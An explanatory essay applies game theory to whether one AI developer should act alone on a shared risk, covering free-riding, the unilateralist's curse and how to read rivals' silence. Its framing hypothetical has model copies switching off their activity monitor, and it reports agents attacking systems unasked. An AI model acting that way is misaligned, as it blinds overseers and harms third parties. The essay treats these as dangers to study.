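# When one developer should act alone against a shared AI risk

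## What it means to act alone on a shared risk

A company that builds advanced AI may discover a danger to people far outside the company and see no sign that its rivals are addressing it. It must then either pay for protection alone or wait. Economists and philosophers have studied similar choices for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and their work points to two opposite mistakes: doing too little and acting too soon.

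In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing a new model six weeks before release. The testers set a few hundred copies to work together on a long software task, and on the third day the copies switch off the program that records their activity, apparently because it slows them down. The company's rivals train their models in much the same way, so those models may well do this too. The head of safety writes to her counterparts at four other companies, describes the result and asks whether they have seen anything like it. Two weeks later, nobody has replied.

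Her suspicion about the rivals is reasonable. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

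A risk is shared when its harm would fall on many parties, whichever of them caused it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an economic model of this situation with two competing firms. Once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the same chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that slows down can therefore still be harmed by its rival's technology.

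A protective action is a step that lowers a shared risk but requires a sacrifice from whoever takes it. Silence here means that the other parties who could act have neither replied nor visibly acted.

### The companies and what they can lose

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. California put a version of the term into law in 2025. The act covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later adjustments, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A company qualifies as soon as it starts training such a model, according to another firm's guide, Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*. Because the threshold is fixed and the best models improve quickly, a model can pass it and still be well short of the best,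 so the ordinary meaning of the term is narrower than the legal one.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Many chips process data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numerical values to improve its output. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast amount of data. Later stages shape how it follows instructions and carries out tasks. Engineers save copies along the way so they can stop a run and resume it later, though the chips still cost money in the meantime.

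A company mostly fears losing its lead, the time by which its models are ahead of a rival's. Leads are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the developers of open models kept up their pace, a three-month halt by the leading company would use up nearly all of the 93-day gap. Public scores measure these gaps incompletely, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

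### Fixing, warning and holding back

The head of safety could start with the company's own systems. Her engineers might retrain the model, or move the recording program to a machine that the model cannot reach. The company pays for the work and gets most of the benefit, in the form of a safer product. The public also benefits, but only from one of several dangerous models becoming less dangerous. If the fix proves unnecessary, the engineers can undo it, and the company has lost some of their time. In other fields, one party can remove a shared risk alone, as when one of two satellites on a collision course moves, but fixing one company's AI model leaves the others unchanged.

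Warning others takes little effort but can hurt the company that does it. The company reveals something about its research, and it may look worse than competitors with the same flaw who kept quiet. Anyone who can use the information benefits, including rivals who contributed nothing to it and, if the warning is public and detailed, attackers. A company can always make a private warning public later, but it can't make a public warning private again.

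Even outsiders with no product to protect hesitate to act on a shared risk. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes independent researchers who find flaws in AI systems and then report them to nobody, or to only one developer when many firms have the same problem. The paper attributes this to a lack of legal protection and the absence of any system for passing findings on. The second obstacle is smaller for a frontier developer, which has lawyers and knows whom to call, but unlike the researchers, it also has competitors.

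A developer that holds back, for example by pausing a training run or delaying a release, gives up revenue and some of its lead. Everyone else gets a somewhat safer world, and rivals also get a chance to catch up. The financial pressure was heavy in 2026. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading toward potentially record-breaking share offerings. OpenAI then postponed its offering for the year while it worked on safety.

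A company can easily end a pause, but it cannot recover the lost weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a paused firm keeps its capability and can resume at any moment. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which training restarts if other developers do not follow. A pause also does nothing about models that already exist. If those models are already too capable for safety research to handle, the danger continues during the pause.

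Companies can combine these steps. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both were moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, years ahead of plan. They had promptly and privately warned the US government. They were also withholding their methods and tightening the safeguards on their models to stop customers from using them to develop similar attacks. That last step is a mild case of holding back, since it gives up far less than stopping a training run would. Of the three steps, the migration does the least for anyone else, because a bank that still runs the old cryptography is no safer after two AI companies replace theirs.

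### What silence can mean

The developer in the example can learn very little from four unanswered letters, because quite different situations produce the same empty inbox.

The other developers may not have noticed the risk. Perhaps the letter went to someone on leave, or none of them has ever run a test into its third day. If only one developer knows about the risk, its sensible next step is to send the others a better letter with the test attached.

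Or the other developers may have looked and disagreed. A rival may have seen the same behavior months ago and concluded that a second recording program catches everything. Companies seldom tell a competitor that its alarm is overblown. This possibility should trouble the head of safety most, because disagreement from four competent teams would be real evidence that her own team has misjudged the risk.

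A third explanation is that everyone sees the danger and is waiting for someone else to take on the burden of acting. Many people inside these companies plainly do see dangers of this kind. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The statement's page gives a count of 1,386 signatories. A company whose own staff signed it is unlikely to be silent because it doesn't know about the danger.

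Antitrust law may also discourage rivals from answering the letter, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition, and an agreement to slow down looks a lot like one. On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed a slower pace of development and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later a group of paying subscribers sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs objected to the companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company deciding to do so on its own. A cautious lawyer at a rival firm might therefore advise against answering the letter, but would see no antitrust problem if the developer delayed its model alone.

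How much cooperation antitrust law prevents is disputed. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One opponent conceded that fear of legal trouble could discourage useful cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Comparing safety test results is also very different from agreeing to slow down, and antitrust law better explains a refusal to discuss pauses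 than a failure to reply at all.

Finally, the others may be acting quietly. Anthropic and OpenAI had known about the cryptographic weaknesses for some time before December 5, and they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. An outsider who had written to either company that autumn with the same discovery might well have heard nothing, even though people there were working on the problem every day. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* also describes a confidential arrangement through which members of the forum, an industry body, share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. When the forum wrote the update, developers outside it had no access, though it planned a trial with some of them.

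Staying silent can itself be a protective action. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and vowed to tell no one. They add that other scientists had plausibly made the same discovery and kept quiet for the same reason. If so, an outside observer could not have told their silence from ignorance.

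The developer can reduce its uncertainty a little before it does anything drastic. It can ask a rival only whether the rival has run the test, which is an easier question to answer than what the test found. It can also go to a government agency. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) points out in a paper on sharing information that developers may brief officials voluntarily and informally. An official who has heard from several companies may know that the problem is already being dealt with.

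### Three considerations

Suppose the inquiries lead nowhere and the release date is now three weeks off. Three considerations bear on what the developer should do.

Free-riding means benefiting from protection while leaving others to provide it. If the developer delays its model, its four rivals become a little safer and keep selling. Each of the five can see the advantage of leaving the delay to another, so all five may wait for someone else to act, even if each would gladly have borne a fifth of the burden. A developer that does act alone may get little protection for what it gives up. In a simulation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a single lab that cuts its research to the level best for the whole industry achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule at that level would bring.

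The unilateralist's curse can affect a group even when everyone in it means well. Several actors can each take a step that affects everybody, and each makes an honest but imperfect judgment about whether it would do good. Because one actor is enough, whether the step happens depends only on the most favorable judgment. Suppose all five developers have found the switched-off recorder, and four have concluded that publishing the details would mainly teach attackers how to escape monitoring. If the fifth disagrees and publishes, attackers can read the details even though the other four held them back. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when someone can undo the step.

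Acting alone can also have a precedent effect, meaning that others later act differently because one party moved first. This effect can be large and fast. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's proposal in September, though an endorsement requires much less sacrifice than a delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a slower mechanism. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices won them over, and Amodei writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is a chief executive describing his own firm's good influence, but the incentive he describes is believable.

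Acting first can also backfire. Rivals may use the time to catch up, and a less careful developer could end up with the most advanced model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic gave a similar reason when it withdrew an earlier pledge to pause. A warning that turns out to be wrong may also make people slower to believe the next one.

These considerations lead to contradictory advice. A company worried about free-riding should distrust its reluctance to act and do somewhat more than its private interest recommends, but one worried about the unilateralist's curse should distrust its confidence, especially when others have the same evidence and have not acted. The free-riding argument also assumes that actors look after themselves, while the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' paper care only about the common good. Frontier developers are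 presumably some mixture of the two, and an outsider cannot easily tell in what proportions.

Whether a developer should act alone depends largely on why its rivals have not acted. If they are waiting for someone else to take on the burden, their inaction is no evidence against the danger, and the case for going first is strong. If they have examined the risk and disagree that it is serious, their inaction is a reason to hold off and check the results again.

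The strength of the unilateralist's curse also depends on the kind of action. It is strongest for publishing an attack in detail, because one company can make that decision for everyone and nobody can reverse it. By contrast, one developer's pause does not stop the other four, so a company that pauses by mistake cannot impose the pause on the industry and bears most of the harm itself. But when a slowdown works only if everyone joins, a single refusal is enough to defeat it, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same curse in reverse.

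The precedent effect could outweigh everything else and is the hardest to predict. It depends partly on which developer acts. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over what others do, but acknowledges that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

### Why cases from outside AI help, and where they mislead

Reasoning like this shows which way each factor pushes, but little about how strongly. Judging their strength requires historical evidence, which is a weak point in the argument for restraint. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity, the proposal that an actor in such a position defer to the group.

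There are few past cases of an AI developer acting alone on a shared risk. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in 2026, Axios said it might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. Nobody yet knows how such decisions will turn out. Satellite operators, health authorities and people who find flaws in software have faced similar choices for longer, sometimes when nobody answered their messages, and the consequences of many of those choices are now known.

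The comparisons have limits. Satellite operators can calculate the chance of a collision from tracking data, so they can compare estimates when they disagree. There is no agreed way to calculate the chance that a swarm of AI agents gets out of control. An AI developer that acts alone may also lose customers to its rivals, whereas a health ministry that does so may hurt its country's trade but won't lose its patients to another ministry.

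With a shared risk, most of the people harmed may never have been customers of the company that caused it. This limits the popular comparison between AI companies and airlines. Huamani and Chan quote a former Homeland Security official, Nick Reese, who would like people to judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. Each airline has a strong reason to pay for safety whatever its competitors do, because a crash kills its own passengers.

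Any collection of past cases will also contain too few in which waiting was right, because there is usually no record when every party waits and nothing bad happens. When one party acts alone, there are press releases and sometimes an official inquiry.

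## Why one actor does too little, and why one actor moves too soon

The record of past cases is patchy, but simple algebra shows how a group whose members all want protection can end up with none. The simplest version is the volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985. In it, one player's sacrifice protects everyone, and each player prefers that someone else make it.

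### Hoping that somebody else will pay

Suppose n companies have found the same flaw, and a public warning from any one of them would get it fixed. If at least one company issues the warning, every company gains b. If none does, they all get nothing. Each company that issues the warning also loses c, which is smaller than b. The companies decide at the same moment and cannot talk first.

If a company were certain that the others would stay silent, it would issue the warning itself, because b − c is better than getting nothing. If it were certain that somebody else would act, it would stay silent. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) noted that this situation differs from other social traps because no single choice is best whatever the others do.

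The game has n tidy solutions, in each of which one company acts and the rest don't, but companies that can't talk have no way to settle on one of them. If the companies are all alike, the natural remaining solution is for each to act with the same probability. Let q be the probability that a company stays out. A company will leave its choice to chance only if acting and staying out pay equally well. Acting pays b − c for certain. Staying out pays b unless the other n − 1 companies all stay out too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). So:

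b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

Solving for q gives (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Now suppose the cost is half the benefit. With two companies, each stays out half the time, so there is a 25 percent chance that nobody acts. With five, each stays out 84 percent of the time, and that chance rises to 42 percent. As the group grows, the chance of no warning approaches 50 percent, even though the cost of a warning stays the same.

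On average, free-riding leaves a company no better off than issuing the warning itself. Both have an expected value of b − c, because the losses when nobody acts cancel out what free-riders save.

People in laboratories do better than this, at least in large groups. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, for a benefit of 10 euros. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three, close to the 29 percent that the formula gives. But the rate was 20 percent in groups of 15, where the formula gives 5 percent, 23 percent in a group of 39, where it gives 2 percent, and 21 percent in a group of about 100, where it gives less than 1 percent. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the largest group, about twenty people paid to volunteer when one would have been enough.

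*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found a similar pattern in groups of two to twelve. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups also failed less often, which contradicts the theory. *Application*, a later reanalysis of their data, estimates that 67 percent of people volunteered in pairs and 20 percent in groups of twelve. At those rates, nobody acts in 11 percent of pairs and 7 percent of groups of twelve. With the cost at a quarter of the benefit, as in the experiment, the formula predicts that failures rise from 6 to 22 percent. The researchers explain the difference by suggesting that people choose with some randomness, and in a big group a little randomness is enough to produce a volunteer.

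That is only mildly reassuring for the AI industry, which has few frontier developers and much higher stakes. Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three failed a third of the time when volunteering cost 5 euros and 59 percent of the time when it cost 8. Raising the cost made no significant difference in the larger groups.

### When delay is the price

Companies rarely decide all at once. Each can look at what the others did this week and choose again next week, while the danger continues. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, modeled this as a waiting game. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, summarize the result. When everyone values the protection equally and each player's cost of providing it is known only to that player, players with higher costs wait longer. The right player, the one with the lowest cost, therefore provides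 the protection, but only after a delay.

The delay is easiest to see when acting is equally bad for every company and they all know how bad it is. If acting is as bad for a company as ten weeks of living with the danger, it will wait another week only if there is about a one-in-ten chance that another company acts during that week. With two companies, each must therefore have about a one-in-ten chance of acting each week, and the average wait is five weeks. With five companies, the other four must together provide that one-in-ten chance, so each has only about a one-in-forty chance of acting each week, and the average wait grows to eight weeks.

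Bilodeau and Slivinski found that the delay can vanish if everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits and the game has an end. Each player then has a last date on which acting is still worthwhile. The player with the latest such date can work out that it will eventually have to act and that the others, knowing this, will wait, so it may as well act at once. Other things being equal, this is the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the greatest impatience or the longest future. For example, they note that professors close to retirement are less likely to volunteer to chair the department. Frontier developers don't publish what a pause would cost them, so the version in which costs are hidden and players wait is probably the closer match.

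In the laboratory, people do wait for others to act. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), bystanders could pay to rescue another participant who was losing money every second. Most people who were alone helped immediately. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Victims still got help sooner in the larger groups, because about 30 percent of participants never helped at all. A victim with one bystander had a 30 percent chance of being matched with someone who would never help, while the chance that all four bystanders in a group would never help was below 1 percent.

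Some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave members of a group thirty seconds in which any one of them could give up one dollar, or four in other sessions, to help a member who had missed a $10 bonus. Between 15 and 36 percent volunteered at the first possible instant, with the highest share when helping cost a dollar and the organizers announced the donors' names. At four dollars, with names still announced, that share fell to 19 percent, and the estimated share who would refuse even if nobody else could help rose from 17 to 42 percent. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers are numerous enough to overcome free-riding, unless the task needs widespread participation. That exception covers a slowdown of the whole industry but not a warning, which one developer can give alone.

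### One optimist is enough

An eager volunteer is welcome when the act is a good one, but can cause harm when nobody is sure whether it is. In 1859 many people in Australia could have released European rabbits into the wild, and the grazier Thomas Austin did. He reportedly expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model of this unilateralist's curse, every actor wants only the common good. The act has the same true value whoever performs it. Each actor estimates that value with a random error, which is independent of the others' errors and as likely to make the estimate too high as too low. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. Auctions have the same structure, because the bidder with the highest estimate wins and so often pays too much.

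Suppose an act's true value is −1, and each judge's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single judge goes ahead only if the error exceeds +1, which happens 16 percent of the time. Five judges all hold back with probability 0.84^5, or 42 percent, so at least one goes ahead 58 percent of the time, even though no judge has become more reckless. If the act were worth +1 instead, a single judge would wrongly hold back 16 percent of the time, while at least one of five would almost certainly act. Adding judges therefore makes the group less likely to miss a good act but more likely to take a harmful one.

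The curse weakens if the developers share their errors, for example because they all rely on the same flawed test. If all five make identical errors, the chance of a mistaken act drops back to 16 percent.

To correct the bias, Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which each actor should lower its chance of acting alone to the level that would be expected to cancel the bias if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to do this, the most obvious being to pool the evidence and debate it. But that takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the evidence is what someone wants to keep secret.

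Actors who can't talk to each other can each discount their own estimate, much as experienced bidders offer less than they think an item is worth. Each actor asks what the act would be worth assuming everyone else judged it less favorably. In the paper's example, good and bad acts are equally common and the errors are about as large as the differences between acts. There, each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, each should require an estimate above 1, which lowers the chance that any of them performs the act worth −1 from about 50 percent to 9 percent.

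In the last approach, "comply in action, defy in thought," actors keep their opinions and change only their conduct. The group could let one member decide, chosen by an arbitrary trait such as height, which brings the 58 percent back to 16. A majority vote brings it down to 3 percent. If a vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and follow the likely result. In a real case of a group deciding together, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February, which produced guidelines for continuing.

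Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear who should get a vote. Counting only those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the idea so bad that they never built the means to do it, as well as the people who would bear the consequences. A vote among five frontier developers on whether to release a dangerous model would exclude both groups.

### Whether history favors the lone actor

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle, partly because of the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with the same clearance presumably thought he shouldn't, so an imagined vote among them would have stopped him. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), an earlier draft of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

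The draft offers several explanations. Successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. Luck may also have played a part, since centuries of bets on science may have been one big bet that happened to succeed. The most practically important explanation is that other forces, such as deference to authority, held people back so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If such a force is still at work, correcting for the curse alone could make matters worse. Free-riding is such a force, and it is strongest where protection is expensive. A developer that is already reluctant to pay for a pause and then also defers to its silent rivals may have double-counted the reasons against acting.

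*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further. It argues that lone actors are already held back by forces including loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things, and that an undiscriminating principle of conformity would slow progress even more. Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for hand-washing, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It says that in areas that call for special caution, such as weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning individuals play only a small part.

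Readers of the essay replied that new technology is more likely to have irreversible global effects, so the past is a poor guide. Another reader answered that people in every age could have said the same. A better reply is that the curse applies to people who share a goal and disagree about the facts, while the Church and Galileo wanted different things, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had a stake in the secrecy. Their disapproval was weak evidence that disclosure would harm the public. Another suggestion was to form opinions independently but choose important actions by combining many people's opinions, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

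Much of this dispute depends on whether the lone actor can undo a mistake. A hospital can try hand-washing on one ward and stop if it doesn't help, but nobody could take back the rabbits once they were released.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Markets benefit from overconfident founders, although most of their ideas fail. Armstrong would worry about the curse where society has no such checks: with small chances of extreme harm, in weakly regulated areas and with new technologies. He wrote that all three applied to future AI, though not to the AI of 2016. The curse is therefore a serious concern for a developer about to release something,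 because there may be no later check to catch a mistake.

### How protective efforts combine

Both models assume that one party is enough. Often it isn't, and then the advice changes. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian builds on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer and uses a city's walls to illustrate three cases. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters, which economists call a best-shot problem. If the city has one wall, its defense may depend on the builders' total effort, or on the weakest link if attackers will come over the lowest point.

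In Varian's model, the party that gains the most per unit of cost ends up doing all the work under both best-shot and summed protection. It does too little because it counts only its own benefit. When efforts are summed and the parties are identical, total effort stays the same however many join, while the total that would be best for the group keeps rising. Under weakest-link protection, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the party that gains the least per unit of cost sets the level for everyone. Even parties that gain equally can get stuck at a low level.

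A warning is a best-shot act, so the volunteer's dilemma fits it well. The unilateralist's curse also applies if the warning could do harm, for example by revealing a method to attackers. The repairs that follow a warning are not best-shot acts, because each company has to make its own.

One developer's pause mostly supplements what others do, and it may reduce the total risk only slightly. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is 9.6 percent, and it falls to 7.8 percent if one stops for good. Suppose instead that one careless developer has a risk of 8 percent and the other four have half a percent each. If one of the careful four stops, the total falls only from 9.8 to 9.4 percent, because most of the risk comes from the careless developer. These figures rest on the large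 assumption that nobody else speeds up or slows down in response.

The curse applies more directly to releasing a model than to holding it back, because a pause by one company leaves the others free to continue. Any one of five developers can release a model with a dangerous ability, and if it publishes the model's weights, it can't recall them. If it instead sells access through its own servers, it can still cut off that access. Releases also earn money, so both profit and overoptimism encourage developers to release.

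The effect reverses when an agreement needs every developer's consent. If a joint pause is worth +1 and five well-meaning companies each judge it with the same error as before, each will favor it 84 percent of the time, but all five will favor it only 42 percent of the time. A good agreement would then fail more often than it succeeds, even if no company considers its profits.

### What silence is worth as evidence

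The head of safety with four unanswered letters can put rough numbers on her doubts. Suppose she starts out 60 percent confident that acting is right. Suppose also that each rival has examined the danger for itself, and would visibly act 30 percent of the time if acting is right and 10 percent if it is wrong.

If acting is right, all four stay silent with probability 0.7^4, or 24 percent. If it is wrong, they all stay silent with probability 0.9^4, or 66 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, weights each of these by her starting belief:

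(0.6 × 0.24) / (0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.66) = 0.35

Her confidence falls from 60 percent to 35.

Free-riding makes the rivals' silence much weaker evidence that she is wrong. Suppose a rival who correctly sees the need to act usually leaves the job to somebody else, so that the 30 percent drops to 12. Silence is then likely whether or not she is right, and her confidence falls only to 58 percent. If the rivals never looked, their silence is no evidence either way, and she stays at 60 percent.

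The 58 percent is a little high because the calculation applies free-riding only to rivals who are right to want action. Rivals who want it by mistake would presumably also be tempted to leave it to others. If their rate falls in the same proportion, from 10 percent to 4, her confidence drops to 51 percent.

She probably doesn't know which explanation is true. If she gives equal weight to careful examination, free-riding at the 12 percent rate and never having looked, four silences lower her estimate from 60 percent to 54. They also raise the chance that nobody looked from a third to about a half, because a rival that never looked is certain to be silent. She would therefore learn something useful just by asking a rival whether it has run the test. If it has, she would move toward the 35 percent case, and if it hasn't, she could disregard its silence.

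The calculation also treats the four rivals as independent. If they all rely on the same outside evaluator, their silence may count as only one judgment, which would lower her confidence only to 54 percent even if the evaluator looked carefully.

Psychologists call the result of skipping this step pluralistic ignorance. As Campos-Mercade describes it, bystanders unsure whether a person needs help see others doing nothing and infer that no help is needed. His experiment ruled this out because participants knew exactly how much the victim was losing. Frontier developers don't have such exact knowledge, so five companies could each begin at 60 percent, assume the other four had judged carefully, and drop to 35, although none of them had examined anything.

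An actor can also make the opposite error and count the same evidence twice. If she discounts for the curse, she has already assumed that everyone else judged the act less favorably. If she then lowers her confidence again because she sees the others hold back, she is discounting twice for the same fact. The advance discount is for decisions made before anyone can see what the others do. Once the others have been silent for two weeks, she should base her adjustment on that silence instead.

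Whether she should act on the resulting number depends on the stakes. At 35 percent, acting makes sense only if the good it would do if she is right is nearly twice the harm it would do if she is wrong. At 58 percent, the good can be about a quarter smaller than the harm. If the danger is grave, delaying her own company's model by a few weeks might be justified at either probability. Publishing instructions for switching off a monitoring program could easily be unjustified even at 58 percent.

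## What others do after one has moved first

The head of safety has so far asked only whether acting is right, but her rivals will react to whatever she does. If her company delays its model, they might delay theirs, carry on as before or try to win its customers. Economists have models of each reaction, and which one is likely depends largely on what the rivals knew beforehand.

### A costly act as evidence

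Warnings are easy to make, and a company that has fallen behind would gladly frighten the company in front into slowing down. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can get rational people to follow her when she has reasons to mislead them. One way is to act first and make a sacrifice in doing so.

*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) illustrates the logic with a simple two-player game. Each player can keep 40 pence or contribute it to a joint project. Every contribution pays both players the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. The leader knows the amount, but the follower doesn't.

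If the follower can't see what the leader does, he goes by the average return of 30 pence and keeps his 40. The leader then contributes only when the return is 60, because at 30 she would give up 40 pence to get 30.

Now he sees her choice before making his own. If he is going to copy her, contributing when the return is 30 pence brings her 60 pence, half of it from his contribution, which is more than the 40 she gives up. When the return is zero, she loses 40 pence by contributing, whether or not he copies her. She therefore contributes when the return is 30 or 60 but not when it is zero. He can work this out too, so if she contributes, he knows that the return averages 45 pence and that he does better by copying her than by keeping his 40. Her contribution convinces him because she would have lost money by contributing to a worthless project.

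Delaying a release could also convince rivals that a danger is real, since companies don't usually give up six weeks of sales over a danger they don't believe in. But if rivals suspect the model was going to be late anyway, they will learn nothing from the delay, because the company wouldn't lose any sales by blaming it on safety.

A first move can also show that a step costs less than others feared. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, describes countries that don't know how much it costs to cut pollution, but know that the cost is about the same for all of them. One country pays to find out, learns that cuts are cheap and can prove it only by making them. The others infer that cuts would be cheap for them too, so they cut more. In a later model (Brandt, 2013), the first cut reveals that pollution does more damage than others thought, which also leads them to cut more.

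The first of these arguments works only if developers face similar costs. A pause may be cheap for a developer with ten other products, so a rival that sells only one learns little from it. Brandt also found an effect similar to the unilateralist's curse. The country that moves first is the one most optimistic about how the others will respond, so it is probably too optimistic.

Finally, a first move can start a norm. Some people will do their share if others do theirs, but they need someone to go first. Anthropic's "race to the top" argument, that good practice at one company puts pressure on the rest, relies partly on this.

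### When others relax

In Hermalin's model, one person's effort doesn't make another's less useful. Potters and colleagues point out that if it did, going first would often lower the total effort. Economists call it crowding out when one party contributes less because another has contributed.

Varian worked out an extreme case in 1994. Suppose two companies can each pay for units of a shared testing laboratory. Alone, company A would pay for 10 units and company B for 8. If A goes first and pays for 3, B adds only 5, because it wants only 8 in total. A has paid for units that B would have bought anyway. A can therefore pay nothing and share a laboratory of 8 units, or pay for all 10 itself. Paying for all 10 makes sense only if the last two units are worth more to A than the price of all 10, so A usually pays nothing. If the companies decided at the same time, the only stable outcome would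 be for A to pay for 10 and B for none. Taking turns thus shrinks the laboratory from 10 units to 8. In Varian's model, taking turns never produces a larger total than deciding at the same time.

*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a laboratory test with pairs of players. Total contributions were lower when players took turns than when they gave simultaneously. But second movers sometimes punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest, which led first movers to give more than the theory predicts. First movers gained no advantage from going first.

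The economist Michael Hoel's 1991 model applies to a country that honestly wants to set an example. As Brandt explains it, each country cuts its emissions until the last unit of cuts costs as much as the country gains from the cleaner environment that unit brings. Each further cut costs a country more than the one before, and its benefit shrinks as total cuts worldwide grow.

Suppose that for each of two countries, one more unit of cuts is worth 12 minus their combined cuts so far, and costs as much as the number of units that country has already cut. If each acts in its own interest, both cut 4 units, where another unit is worth 4 and costs 4. If one country then raises its cuts to 6, another unit is worth only 2 to the other country but still costs it 4, so it reduces its cuts to 3. Total cuts rise from 8 to 9, because the second country's reduction offsets half of the leader's 2 extra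 units.

In Hoel's worst case, total emissions rise because the leader has weakened its position in later bargaining. In the same example, the best joint agreement has each country cut 4.8 units, for a total of 9.6. Each country's benefits minus costs would be 57.6, compared with 56 if there were no agreement and no unilateral commitment, so both should sign. But if one country has already committed to cutting 6 units whatever happens, the other gets 63 without signing, so it will turn the agreement down. Unless they find another agreement, total cuts are 9 units instead of 9.6, and the country that committed gets 49.5. Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to push its government into cutting alone.

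When one party restricts a harmful activity, the activity can also move elsewhere. If one country's climate rules raise the price of its steel, buyers may turn to a neighbor whose steelworks pollute more. Likewise, if a developer holds back a model, its customers may switch to a rival.

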